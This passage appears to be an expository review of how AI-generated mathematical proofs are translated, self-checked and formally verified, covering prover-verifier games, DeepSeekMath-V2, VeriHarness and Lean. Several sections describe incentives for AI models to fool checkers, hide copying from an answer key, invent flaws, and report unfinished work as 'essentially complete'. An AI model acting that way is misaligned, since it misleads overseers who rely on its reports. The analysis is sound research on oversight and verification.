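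In the theoretical game, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for more convincing text, even when the answer is wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in that case both roles are trying to trick the checker. This does no harm at a stable outcome, where the checker scores every wrong solution zero. But a checker that is still learning makes mistakes, and Kim and Lee use a different reward in practice.

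The translator writes four versions of each solution. As in the original game, v′ compares each version's score with the batch average, but here the training program also divides the difference by the standard deviation. In the faithful role, the rules are:

- If the version changes the generator's answer, the reward is −2.
- If it keeps the answer but v′ is zero or negative, the reward is also −2.
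- If it keeps the answer and v′ is positive, the reward is v′ when the answer is correct and −v′ when it is wrong.

The table applies these rules to four translations of the wrong solution, with invented scores.

| Translation | Score | v′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes the answer to 168 | 4 | 0.85 | −2 |
| keeps 126 and argues for it persuasively | 3 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| keeps 126 and argues for it vaguely | 2 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
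| keeps 126 and makes it plain that this counts only today's books | −5 | −1.70 | −2 |

The translator loses two points for correcting the mistake, since that isn't its job. The persuasive version of the wrong answer earns less than the vague one, though the same text would have earned 0.57 in the sneaky role. Those results are desirable, but the translator also loses two points for the last version, which makes the mistake easiest to see. With only four versions in a batch, v′ can't exceed about 1.7, so a wrong translation with an above-average score always earns more than one with a below-average score. The rule weakens the incentive to make wrong answers look plausible but doesn't remove it.

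### What the accuracy figures measure

On 1,024 test problems, the trained generator was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. The translator's answer matched the generator's in 99.8% of cases. By these figures, translation almost eliminates the legibility tax.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt gives the faithful translator the answer to end with. A program that only copied that answer would have scored 57.0%. The tax has disappeared only if the translations are also easier to check, and there is little evidence that they are. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the checker in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the checker became more robust. Beyond that, Kim and Lee rely on their own reading of sample outputs, which became shorter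 and more structured. They ran no trial with people. Roytburg and colleagues point out that researchers have defined legibility inconsistently, using weak checkers, AI judges or human readers, but Kim and Lee report no comparable measurement for their translations.

In the library problem, the untrained translator's version was wordy, but it included the sum 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator worked out that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gave the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same multiplication and gave the answer as 126. Most readers can supply the missing sum, and one example is little evidence of how often this happens. Still, the prompt had asked for every step, and a weak checker should discourage leaving one out. Perhaps this checker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could do the addition itself. Kim and Lee report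 that a preliminary run with a checker a third of that size improved legibility only to a limited extent.

The comparison with the original game has problems too. The generator and translator were both versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, so the results may not carry over to current systems. The translator also began with a finished solution, whereas the baseline had to write its explanation without reasoning first. A fairer baseline would let a single model reason in private, then write a separate solution and show the checker only that. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the benefit comes from using a second model or only from writing the solution separately from the reasoning.

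### Justifying an answer and reporting how it was reached

The main objection concerns the word "faithful". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two senses. In work on reasoning, the word usually means that a text reflects how the model reached its answer, while in an older sense from text generation it means that the input supports the text. Kim and Lee require less than either. Their prompt asks the translator to keep the generator's reasoning, but their reward compares only the final answers, so a translator can replace the generator's argument with another.

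A reader who wants to know whether a proof is right doesn't need to know how its author found it, because a valid proof establishes its theorem either way. If the generator finds the age of Shawna's father by writing 7² − 2² = 45, a translator can replace this with 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. The generator didn't get there that way, but the new steps are a better argument for anyone who wants to check the age. The reader still has to check those steps, because a matching answer doesn't prove that they are valid.

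Replacing the chain of thought with a translation can remove evidence of what the system did. Suppose again that the generator copies 45 from the teacher's answer key and records this in its chain of thought. The translator writes the two multiplications instead. The answers match and every line is true, but the translation doesn't mention the key. *ReFIne* (2025) treats being easy to follow and being faithful as separate training aims. This translation would fail its definition of faithfulness, which requires a model to state everything that influenced its solution.

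A developer could also reward the translator for keeping the generator's steps, which would solve part of the problem. But the generator's text may itself be misleading, in which case an exact translation would be misleading too. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains of thought that play a part in the model's computation from those that mainly rationalise an answer afterwards.

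Anyone monitoring the system therefore needs the original chain of thought as well as the translation. Kirchner and colleagues' second reason also supports this, because keeping training pressure off the generator's chain of thought helps oversight only if a person or another model reads it.

### Rewriting research proofs

Even when only the truth of the result matters, the rewriting can go wrong. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solves research problems in mathematics and then writes up the solutions. Several agents running on GPT-5.5 prove small claims, and a fresh instance of the same model checks each proof. The system stores the accepted claims and records which ones depend on which. Once the accepted claims include the target theorem, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 turns the collection into a paper.

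In the largest of Liu and colleagues' six case studies, the system accumulated 3,157 accepted claims, 664 of which were needed for the theorem. Writing out those 664 in order would be accurate but unreadable, so the writing agent has to rearrange and compress them. The researchers say that this introduces errors far more often than the original search did, usually when the agent merges several claims into one, but they give no error rate. In another case, the first draft misstated a key lemma even though the claims behind it were sound. An error in the translation therefore doesn't prove that the original solution was wrong.

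Their remedy is to treat the manuscript as new mathematics and send it back to the checker until it passes. This caught the misstated lemma, but in the largest case study the human authors still found a true lemma with an incomplete proof. Even after the rewriting, experts typically needed a week or two to check results that the system had produced in a day or two.

Summaries of unfinished work have a different weakness. Liu and colleagues found that a model's summaries are too optimistic by default, describing an argument with one condition still unproved as "essentially complete". They now assign the summaries to an agent that sees only the problem and the accepted mathematics, and they forbid it to estimate progress in numbers. Its reports deliberately leave out the system's inner workings, which suits a mathematician who wants to know what has been proved so far but would be of little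 use to someone investigating how the agents behaved.

Translation into a formal language carries a similar risk. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI claims that a solution can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). It published a 166-page text and a version in Lean, a proof assistant. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that an estimate in Lemma 8.6 is weaker in the Lean version than in the text. If so, Lean's acceptance of the formal proof doesn't show that this passage of the text is correct.

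Readers may also want to learn from a proof, as well as know that it is correct. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the text was "not written for humans" and needed serious rewriting. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) regards putting a formal proof into ordinary sentences as relatively easy, but argues that the result would still serve mainly to certify the theorem, because a good explanation depends on the audience and the mathematical context. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, cites Henri Poincaré for a similar distinction between knowing that nothing blocks a route and knowing the reasons for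 taking it.

A translation can be too smooth. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and the new ideas only briefly. He adds that polishing can make hard and routine steps look equally easy, whereas human authors leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. He also values authors' accounts of their insights and false starts. A mathematician who hopes to reuse a method may therefore want to know how the solution was found, even though the theorem's truth doesn't depend on it.

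*Explorable Proofs* (2026) presents a tool that gives readers more than a finished text. It connects a written proof to a formal version in AI-generated Lean code, so that readers can explore the proof through examples. However, the code is itself a translation, and an error in it could mislead readers about the written proof.

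## The case for one model that checks its own work

Danus, a system for research mathematics by Liu and colleagues, relies on self-verification, in which the same model generates and checks the work. A developer may have little choice when the generator is the strongest model available, because weaker models may be unable to follow a hard proof.

Some evidence supports preferring the strongest checker. Song and colleagues found that filtering improved a generator's answers more when the checker was more capable. When one model both generated and checked the answers, and the checking method was suitable, the relative benefit also grew with the amount of computation used to train the model.

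But a model that writes good proofs may still judge them badly. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) had current models judge 888 AI-written proofs that mathematicians with doctoral training had already assessed. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second at writing proofs for the undergraduate problems but accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5, which ranked first, accepted 27%. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary proofs, because the researchers chose plausible proofs on which another model's verdicts varied.

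Self-verification also relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues that this idea comes from computational complexity theory and should be irrelevant to language models to the extent that they retrieve approximate matches from their training instead of working solutions out. The advantage of checking also varies widely between tasks, as the examples of Sudoku and trivia showed, so the general principle can't establish whether a model will gain from checking its own proofs.

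A model can also check its work in a new conversation that contains only the finished solution and an instruction to find faults. While solving the problem, the model built on its own earlier sentences, including any false assumptions. In the new conversation, the same weights receive different input and may produce a different judgement.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to judge its own proofs

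*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write mathematical proofs and to check them. Rewarding a model only for its final answer did not suit this task, because many proof problems have no final answer. Models trained this way also tended to accept proofs with obvious flaws.

The researchers trained the checker first. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, and an existing DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then graded a sample. The rubric gives 1 to a complete proof with every step justified, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

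The checker reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a grade. If s is the expert's grade and s′ the checker's, the reward is

R = 1 − |s′ − s|

as long as the report follows the required format. A checker that gives a perfect grade to a worthless proof earns nothing, and one that gives a perfect grade to a proof worth 0.5 earns half a point.

Because this reward depends only on the grade, a checker could earn it by giving a flawed proof the correct grade and justifying that grade with an invented flaw. To prevent this, the experts scored some of the checker's reports, and the researchers used these scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with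 no loss of accuracy in the grades. The checker was trained to raise this score, however, so some of the increase may not reflect better reports.

When Kong and colleagues closed this loophole by giving models credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if they also gave a sound reason, the rejection rate fell by 12.3 percentage points on average.

The meta-verifier does nothing about errors that the checker overlooks. Under its instructions, a report that finds no faults counts as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the reward for the grade discourages the checker from overlooking errors.

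### The reward for honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues next trained the generator, using the checker's grades as its reward. They had noticed that when a generator wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. This fits the argument about context, but the checker had also received special training, so the observation doesn't show how much a fresh context alone helps.

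To improve these self-assessments, they had the generator follow each proof with a report in the checker's format. The reward for a correctly formatted response is

R = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (value of the self-assessment).

The checker grades the proof. The value of the self-assessment is 1 minus the difference between the generator's own grade and the checker's, with the result multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the report. The table covers the case where the meta-verifier finds nothing wrong with the report.

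| Checker's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that fails to prove a theorem gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success. It gets the highest reward for finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before it finishes.

Here, an honest self-assessment is one that agrees with the checker. Suppose the checker misses a fatal flaw in a proof and gives it a grade of 1. If the generator reports the flaw and grades itself 0, it earns 0.76. If it calls the proof perfect, it earns 1. The reward therefore encourages the generator to admit errors that the checker can find, but discourages it from admitting errors that the checker would miss.

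### More checking in place of human labels

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and the checker needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues replaced most of the human labelling with repeated checks:

1. The checker writes several independent reports on each new proof.
2. For each report that finds a fault, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and the report counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
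3. If enough valid reports agree on the lowest grade given, the proof receives that grade. If no report contains a confirmed fault, it receives 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to human experts.

The method assumes that a flaw missed in one reading may turn up in another, and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. Extra readings can't help with a flaw the checker never detects. In the last two rounds of training, the method's automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no figures.

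The parts of the system share much of their training. The meta-verifier began as a separate model, but the improved checker learned to do both jobs. In each round, the generator started from the checker's weights and then trained on writing proofs. From the second round on, the new checker started from a model that combined the skills of the previous round's generator and checker. So during training, the checker that graded the generator had different weights but much of the same training. In the final contest runs, the last generator both wrote the proofs and checked them.

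People wrote the rubrics, graded the first proofs and the first checker reports, and labelled later proofs with the checker's help. After that, human judgement influenced the model only through what the model had learned from those grades. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' game, which needed a known answer for every training problem, DeepSeek's method needs none, which is an advantage on unsolved problems. However, it cannot correct a mistake that the checker and the meta-verifier both make consistently.

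### The contest results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the model first wrote 64 proofs and 64 reports on each, or 4,096 checks before any revision. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight reports, preferably ones that had found faults, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search ended after 16 rounds or once a proof had passed all 64 checks.

| Contest | Result |
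|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% of the points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of a fifth, 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, a North American contest for undergraduates | 11 of 12 problems and one with minor errors, 118 of 120 points |

The two olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports scores of 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, a separate collection of olympiad-style problems.

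Mathematical experts, not the contests' own juries, graded the contest proofs, and Shao and colleagues describe the graders of IMO-ProofBench as "our experts". IMO judges did award Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think its gold-medal grade, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Pushes Open-Source Math AI to Olympiad Heights*. DeepSeek's results had not yet been independently evaluated when that article appeared.

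The agreement between the model and the experts matters more to the argument for self-verification than the medals do. Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the other problems it typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs. That is encouraging, but the model fully solved all but four of the 24 problems in the three contests, and four are too few to estimate how often it would accept a wrong proof.

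A larger test used 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The model's proofs improved as it revised them up to seven times, and the proofs it graded highest were better than average. However, DeepSeek's own checker scored these proofs, and the generator had been trained to score well with earlier versions of that checker.

### Learning to check can improve the generator

DeepSeek trained checking and writing together, so we can't tell from its results what each contributed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the two skills separately in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. For each of three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, they trained one copy only to solve mathematical problems and another only to judge whether its own answers were right. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps, with rewards calculated from known answers. The judging copy was trained on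 equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it could not score well by judging every answer right.

The researchers then tested each copy on problems from six collections. The table gives the average accuracy and average text length in tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens |
| 3 billion | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens |
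| 7 billion | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens |

A model trained to judge solutions, and never rewarded for solving problems, solved about as many as a model trained only to solve them, and it wrote less. Chen and colleagues suggest that it became better at recognising when its reasoning had gone wrong. To support this, they gave copies of the 7-billion-parameter model partial solutions with planted mistakes, and the copy trained to judge recovered more often. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best and raised the averages to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%.

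They also claim that the benefit runs in one direction, because training a model to solve problems did not make it a correspondingly better judge. The evidence is clearest in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Learning to solve left its accuracy at judging another model's solutions almost unchanged at 46%, while learning to judge raised it to 62%. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, learning to solve raised this accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as learning to judge did (69.5%). Chen and colleagues tested no larger models and no subject other than mathematics, so the asymmetry may not hold for the models people now use for difficult work.

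Their result supports teaching a generator to check. It gives weaker support for relying on the generator's verdict, since a developer could train a model this way and still have another checker review its work.

### What the same weights can gain from new evidence

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes the conditions of the check without changing the models' weights. It uses Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, each as both generator and checker, on long office and programming tasks that end in a report, a spreadsheet or a program. The generator attempts each task ten times. The checker can see all ten attempts, open the source files and run calculations, but it has no answer key.

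In their example, the task is to state a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, a third takes 120 million from the final report, and all three give the currency as dollars. One instance of the model looks at the disagreement, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and settles on 120 million. Another instance looks for errors the attempts share and finds that the currency should be euros. A third reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

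The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| The model reads all ten and chooses | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| The same, with access to files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
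| Best of the ten, chosen by the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full method gained 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude. Models did some of the grading, and on one benchmark Claude Opus 4.8 was itself the grader. But the method also gained 4.9 points with Gemini and 4.2 with Claude on SpreadsheetBench 2, where a program compares the finished workbook with a reference cell by cell.

Zhang and colleagues list four reasons why a model may catch errors that it made as a generator. Their experiments give a rough idea of how much each contributes:

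- **Exposed alternatives.** Ten attempts reveal disagreements that a single attempt would hide. On one benchmark, choosing among Claude's attempts gained 6.1 points where they disagreed and only 0.6 where they all gave the same answer.
- **Focused checking.** The checker can concentrate on particular claims. Handling disagreements and shared claims in one context instead of two cost 0.8 points with either model.
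- **Evidence from the environment.** The checker can return to a source with a specific doubt in mind. Giving the model that reads all ten attempts access to files and tools added 2.1 points for Gemini and 1.0 for Claude.
- **Accumulated skills.** The researchers wrote 18 short guides to checking particular kinds of document. Removing them cost 2.1 points for Gemini and 2.3 for Claude.

The context experiment compared one checking context with two. Both setups kept checking separate from the generator's context, so the experiment didn't measure what the checker gains by not seeing the generator's conversation. The guides, which contain human knowledge about where such work usually goes wrong, made a larger difference. In a further experiment, the model wrote its own guides after seeing how the benchmark had graded its failures. These did better than the human ones on new tasks, but the feedback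 still came from outside the model.

Errors shared by all ten attempts remained a weakness. In that benchmark, 34% of the values on which all of Claude's attempts agreed were wrong. The checker never rejected a claim that every attempt had right. But in about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result when the mistake was in a later step.

### How much a model leaves unrecognised

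A model checking its answer to a mathematics problem often has only the problem statement to consult, whereas an office task comes with source files. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested self-checking on 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose whole-number answers are easy to grade. Each model attempted every problem eight times, then chose the answer it judged most likely to be correct.

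GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a correct one on only 36 (41.9%). It recovered 36% of the improvement that eight attempts made possible, and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43%. The stronger generator left more correct answers unrecognised. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that the benefit of self-checking grows with training compute, because a better generator can still gain more from checking.

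Jain calls this a structural ceiling on self-improvement and an argument for outside checks such as formal proof. The claim of a structural ceiling goes too far, because Jain's models chose among their own answers without DeepSeek's training in criticism or a source of new evidence, either of which might narrow the gap. Part of the study also supports self-verification. When a stronger model from another family chose among the answers, it did 3.5 percentage points better than the generator, but a weaker one did 2.3 points worse. The study used only 86 problems, so these are differences of three problems and two problems, and neither is firm.

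Lu, Teehan and colleagues note in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) that earlier studies rarely compared a model's checks of its own work with checks by other models. Such comparisons are also hard to interpret. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with those solutions, so they may have been harder to check.

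Changing facts present another difficulty. After models had learned the cure for a fictitious disease, Davidson and colleagues trained them on sentences that named a different one. The models then gave the new cure when asked for it, but often said yes to both when asked whether each substance was the cure. The new sentences had never stated that the old answer was wrong. A model that checks its own work could therefore approve an outdated claim that it would no longer make.

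The same study also found a result that favours self-checking. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to supply an answer much faster than the ability to recognise it. Davidson and colleagues warn against treating all gaps between producing and recognising answers as one phenomenon, and they distinguish recalling facts from solving problems and from aesthetic judgement, where quality is hard to measure objectively. DeepSeek's rubric reduces the dependence on memory in one respect, because a proof that cites a result from a paper must also prove that result.

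### What keeps these proofs readable

All of these systems are scored on whether their work is correct, and none uses a weaker checker to discourage gaps. DeepSeek's checker, however, follows a human-written rubric.

That rubric rewards some of what a reader needs. A sound proof with omitted details earns only 0.5, and a full grade requires every step to be "clearly demonstrated". The generator's prompt also calls for a solution that is "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow". The experts' first grades gave the checker examples of how much detail a trained mathematician expects, so it could learn to mark down gaps that it was able to fill itself.

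It is uncertain how well this lesson lasts. In the automatic labelling, a proof loses points for an omission only if some report mentions it. If every instance of the checker fills the same gap without comment, the proof receives a 1 and becomes an example of complete reasoning for the next checker. Human graders could correct this drift, but they supplied no labels in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues did not test how quickly or accurately people could judge the finished proofs.

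The rubric also leaves out much of what makes a proof easy to follow. A proof that works through forty cases can earn full marks even if a single idea would have covered them all. A proof that buries its main idea in routine algebra can too, as long as every step is there. The rubric thus rewards the generator for completeness, but not for brevity or good organisation.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, examined such differences among correct solutions to 382 competition problems. They measured qualities such as conciseness, simplicity of argument and avoidance of heavy calculation, most of which were only weakly related to a model's accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote solutions about 3.5 times as long as necessary, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise ones. Prompts could change each quality but often moderately reduced correctness. Because language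 models made the measurements, the figures are at best an indirect guide to what people find readable.

Chen and colleagues' shorter solutions likewise leave a reader with less text, but nobody tested whether people could follow it. VeriHarness instead produces a record that links each disputed claim to a check, the evidence and a verdict. A reader who doubts the euro figure can check it in the source file without following the model's reasoning. This is seldom possible with a pure proof, because the reasoning is the evidence.

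*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) proposes that mathematicians who publish AI-generated results write the explanations themselves, replace long calculations with conceptual accounts where they can, and take full responsibility for correctness, which requires them to understand every argument. Even a correct proof would fail this standard if only the model that generated it could check it, because no human author could yet vouch for it.

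## The case for proof assistants and tests

When the checker is a model, nobody can predict which errors it will miss. The alternative is an ordinary program whose rules people wrote and can inspect. In mathematics this is usually a proof assistant, which checks proofs written in a formal language. In software it is usually a test suite, a set of sample inputs paired with the correct outputs.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues make the usual argument for proof assistants in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Language models are getting better at reasoning, but their unreliability limits their use in research. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a program can catch the mistakes.

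### What Lean checks

Lean, the proof assistant that OpenAI used for its 2026 results, treats a statement and its proof as two pieces of code. A small program called the kernel applies a fixed set of logical rules to check that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The kernel is separate from the model that wrote the proof and from the tools that help an author find steps. It rejects any invalid step they produce, so a user has to trust the kernel but not the author.

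Suppose a generator claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. Both numbers are multiples of 53, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. It remains to show that no larger number divides both. In Lean, this could look as follows:

```lean
theorem no_larger (d a b : Int)
    (h₁ : 212 = d * a) (h₂ : 159 = d * b) : 53 = d * (a - b) :=
  calc (53 : Int) = 212 - 159 := rfl
    _ = d * a - d * b := by rw [h₁, h₂]
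    _ = d * (a - b) := (Int.mul_sub d a b).symm
```

The statement, in the first two lines, is that for any whole numbers d, a and b, if 212 = d × a and 159 = d × b, then 53 = d × (a − b). So any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 53, and therefore can't be larger than 53.

The last three lines are the proof. The command `rfl` has Lean calculate both sides and confirm that they are equal. The command `rw` replaces 212 and 159 with the products from the two assumptions. The last line uses the library theorem that d × (a − b) equals d × a − d × b, and `.symm` applies it from right to left.

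If the generator had claimed 51, the proof would have had to begin with 51 = 212 − 159. The kernel would reject that line no matter how persuasive the surrounding explanation was.

Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof, so anyone who receives a Lean file should look for that word first. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that the formal proofs contained no `sorry`. A careful reader would also ask Lean to list the axioms a proof uses, because an author can declare a claim as an axiom instead of proving it.

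### Self-Proving models

Checking one kind of answer may not require a general language for proofs. Amit and colleagues trained Self-Proving models, which answer a question and then have to prove to a verification program that the answer is right. People write this program by hand for one type of question and prove that it is sound, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

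Their example is the greatest common divisor. Given two numbers x₀ and x₁, the model sends its answer y together with two whole numbers z₀ and z₁, known as Bézout coefficients. The program accepts if

y = z₀ × x₀ + z₁ × x₁, and y divides both x₀ and x₁.

For 212 and 159, the model can send 53 with the coefficients 1 and −1. The program confirms that 212 − 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. As in the Lean proof, any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so none can be larger than 53.

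A wrong answer fails one of the two conditions, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 51 does not divide 212. The number 1 divides both 212 and 159, but no coefficients can produce it, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The program needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions with remainder, and it does not have to find the divisor itself.

Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that the program accepts its answer to a randomly drawn question. If that probability is β, the model answers correctly with a probability of at least β − s. Verifiability is an average over questions, but soundness holds for every question, so a user can rely on a particular answer that passes the check.

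The researchers trained small networks, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proofs written |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the program's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

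The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor through repeated division. They helped far more than reinforcement learning did, even though the program checks only the final coefficients. Reinforcement learning also took more than a month on a single graphics processor. It requires a model that already produces some acceptable proofs, because the model learns only from those.

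In the second row, the program rejected 39.7% of the answers, but only 1.2% of all the answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. In those cases, the model had found the right divisor but the wrong coefficients. A sound checker protects the user from wrong answers, but its rejection may be very weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

The experiment demonstrates the method on an easy task, since any computer can find a greatest common divisor directly. The theory extends to every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in polynomial space, meaning with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. But a model may not be able to learn the honest generator's role, even when a protocol exists. With current methods, each type of question also needs its own verification program and trained model.

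Amit and colleagues point out that a model trained to write Lean proofs is also a Self-Proving model. Lean's kernel is the hand-written checker, and it can check proofs of any claim someone can state formally.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel compares a proof with a formal statement. It cannot establish that the statement means what the mathematician wanted to know.

Suppose a model translates "the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53" as "53 divides 212 and 53 divides 159". The translation is true and easy to prove, but it omits "greatest", so it would still be true with 1 in place of 53. Most readers would notice the omission in a claim this short, but when a research theorem rests on dozens of definitions, a similar omission could be in any of them.

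Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the natural numbers, which include no negatives, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean. Contradictory assumptions can also cause mistakes. Lean will accept a proof that every common divisor of 212 and 159 greater than 60 equals 7, because no such divisor exists and the claim therefore has no counterexample.

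The risk grows when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, a process called autoformalization. The kernel usually rejects a false statement, but it can accept a true one that is weaker than intended and may be easier to prove. A system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something could therefore drift towards statements that omit part of the intended meaning.

People can guard against this by writing the statement themselves, or by reading it and its definitions closely. They can also try the definitions on known cases. For example, a sensible definition of the greatest common divisor should let Lean prove that 6 is the answer for 12 and 18, and that 1 is not. These checks take far less work than checking the whole proof, which is probably the best practical argument for proof assistants. A proof may run to many thousands of lines, but a reader who trusts the kernel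 can skip nearly all of them.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how a translation into Lean can go wrong even when the theorem may be right. According to Gamburd, the proof took 88 hours, and a second model then formalized it in another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study behind *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution even though it doesn't match Lemma 8.6 of the paper. OpenAI replies that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

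If Hansen is right, the theorem stands, and the doubtful lemma matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. But a mathematician who hopes to learn the method from the paper has to check that lemma by hand.

### The unit-distance disproof

Mathematicians can also check an AI's proof by reading it, but this is slow and requires specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, says that correctness is hard to establish in such cases without expert review.

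A much-discussed review of this kind followed in May, when OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid does slightly better, with

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this limitation. The model's proof constructs arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

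The evidence for this result is the proof, since nobody could confirm it by drawing the points and counting. With δ = 0.014, the factor n^δ reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹. The proof's approach is unexpected. Erdős's construction can be understood through the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems and used deep results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

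External mathematicians checked the argument, and nine of them wrote a companion paper. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter, human-verified version of the proof, with an overview, in about four pages, and traces its crucial ideas to earlier work by human mathematicians. In his contribution, Thomas Bloom asks whether the proof has taught mathematicians anything about the problem. He answers with "a moderated yes", because number theory is more relevant to such questions than they had suspected.

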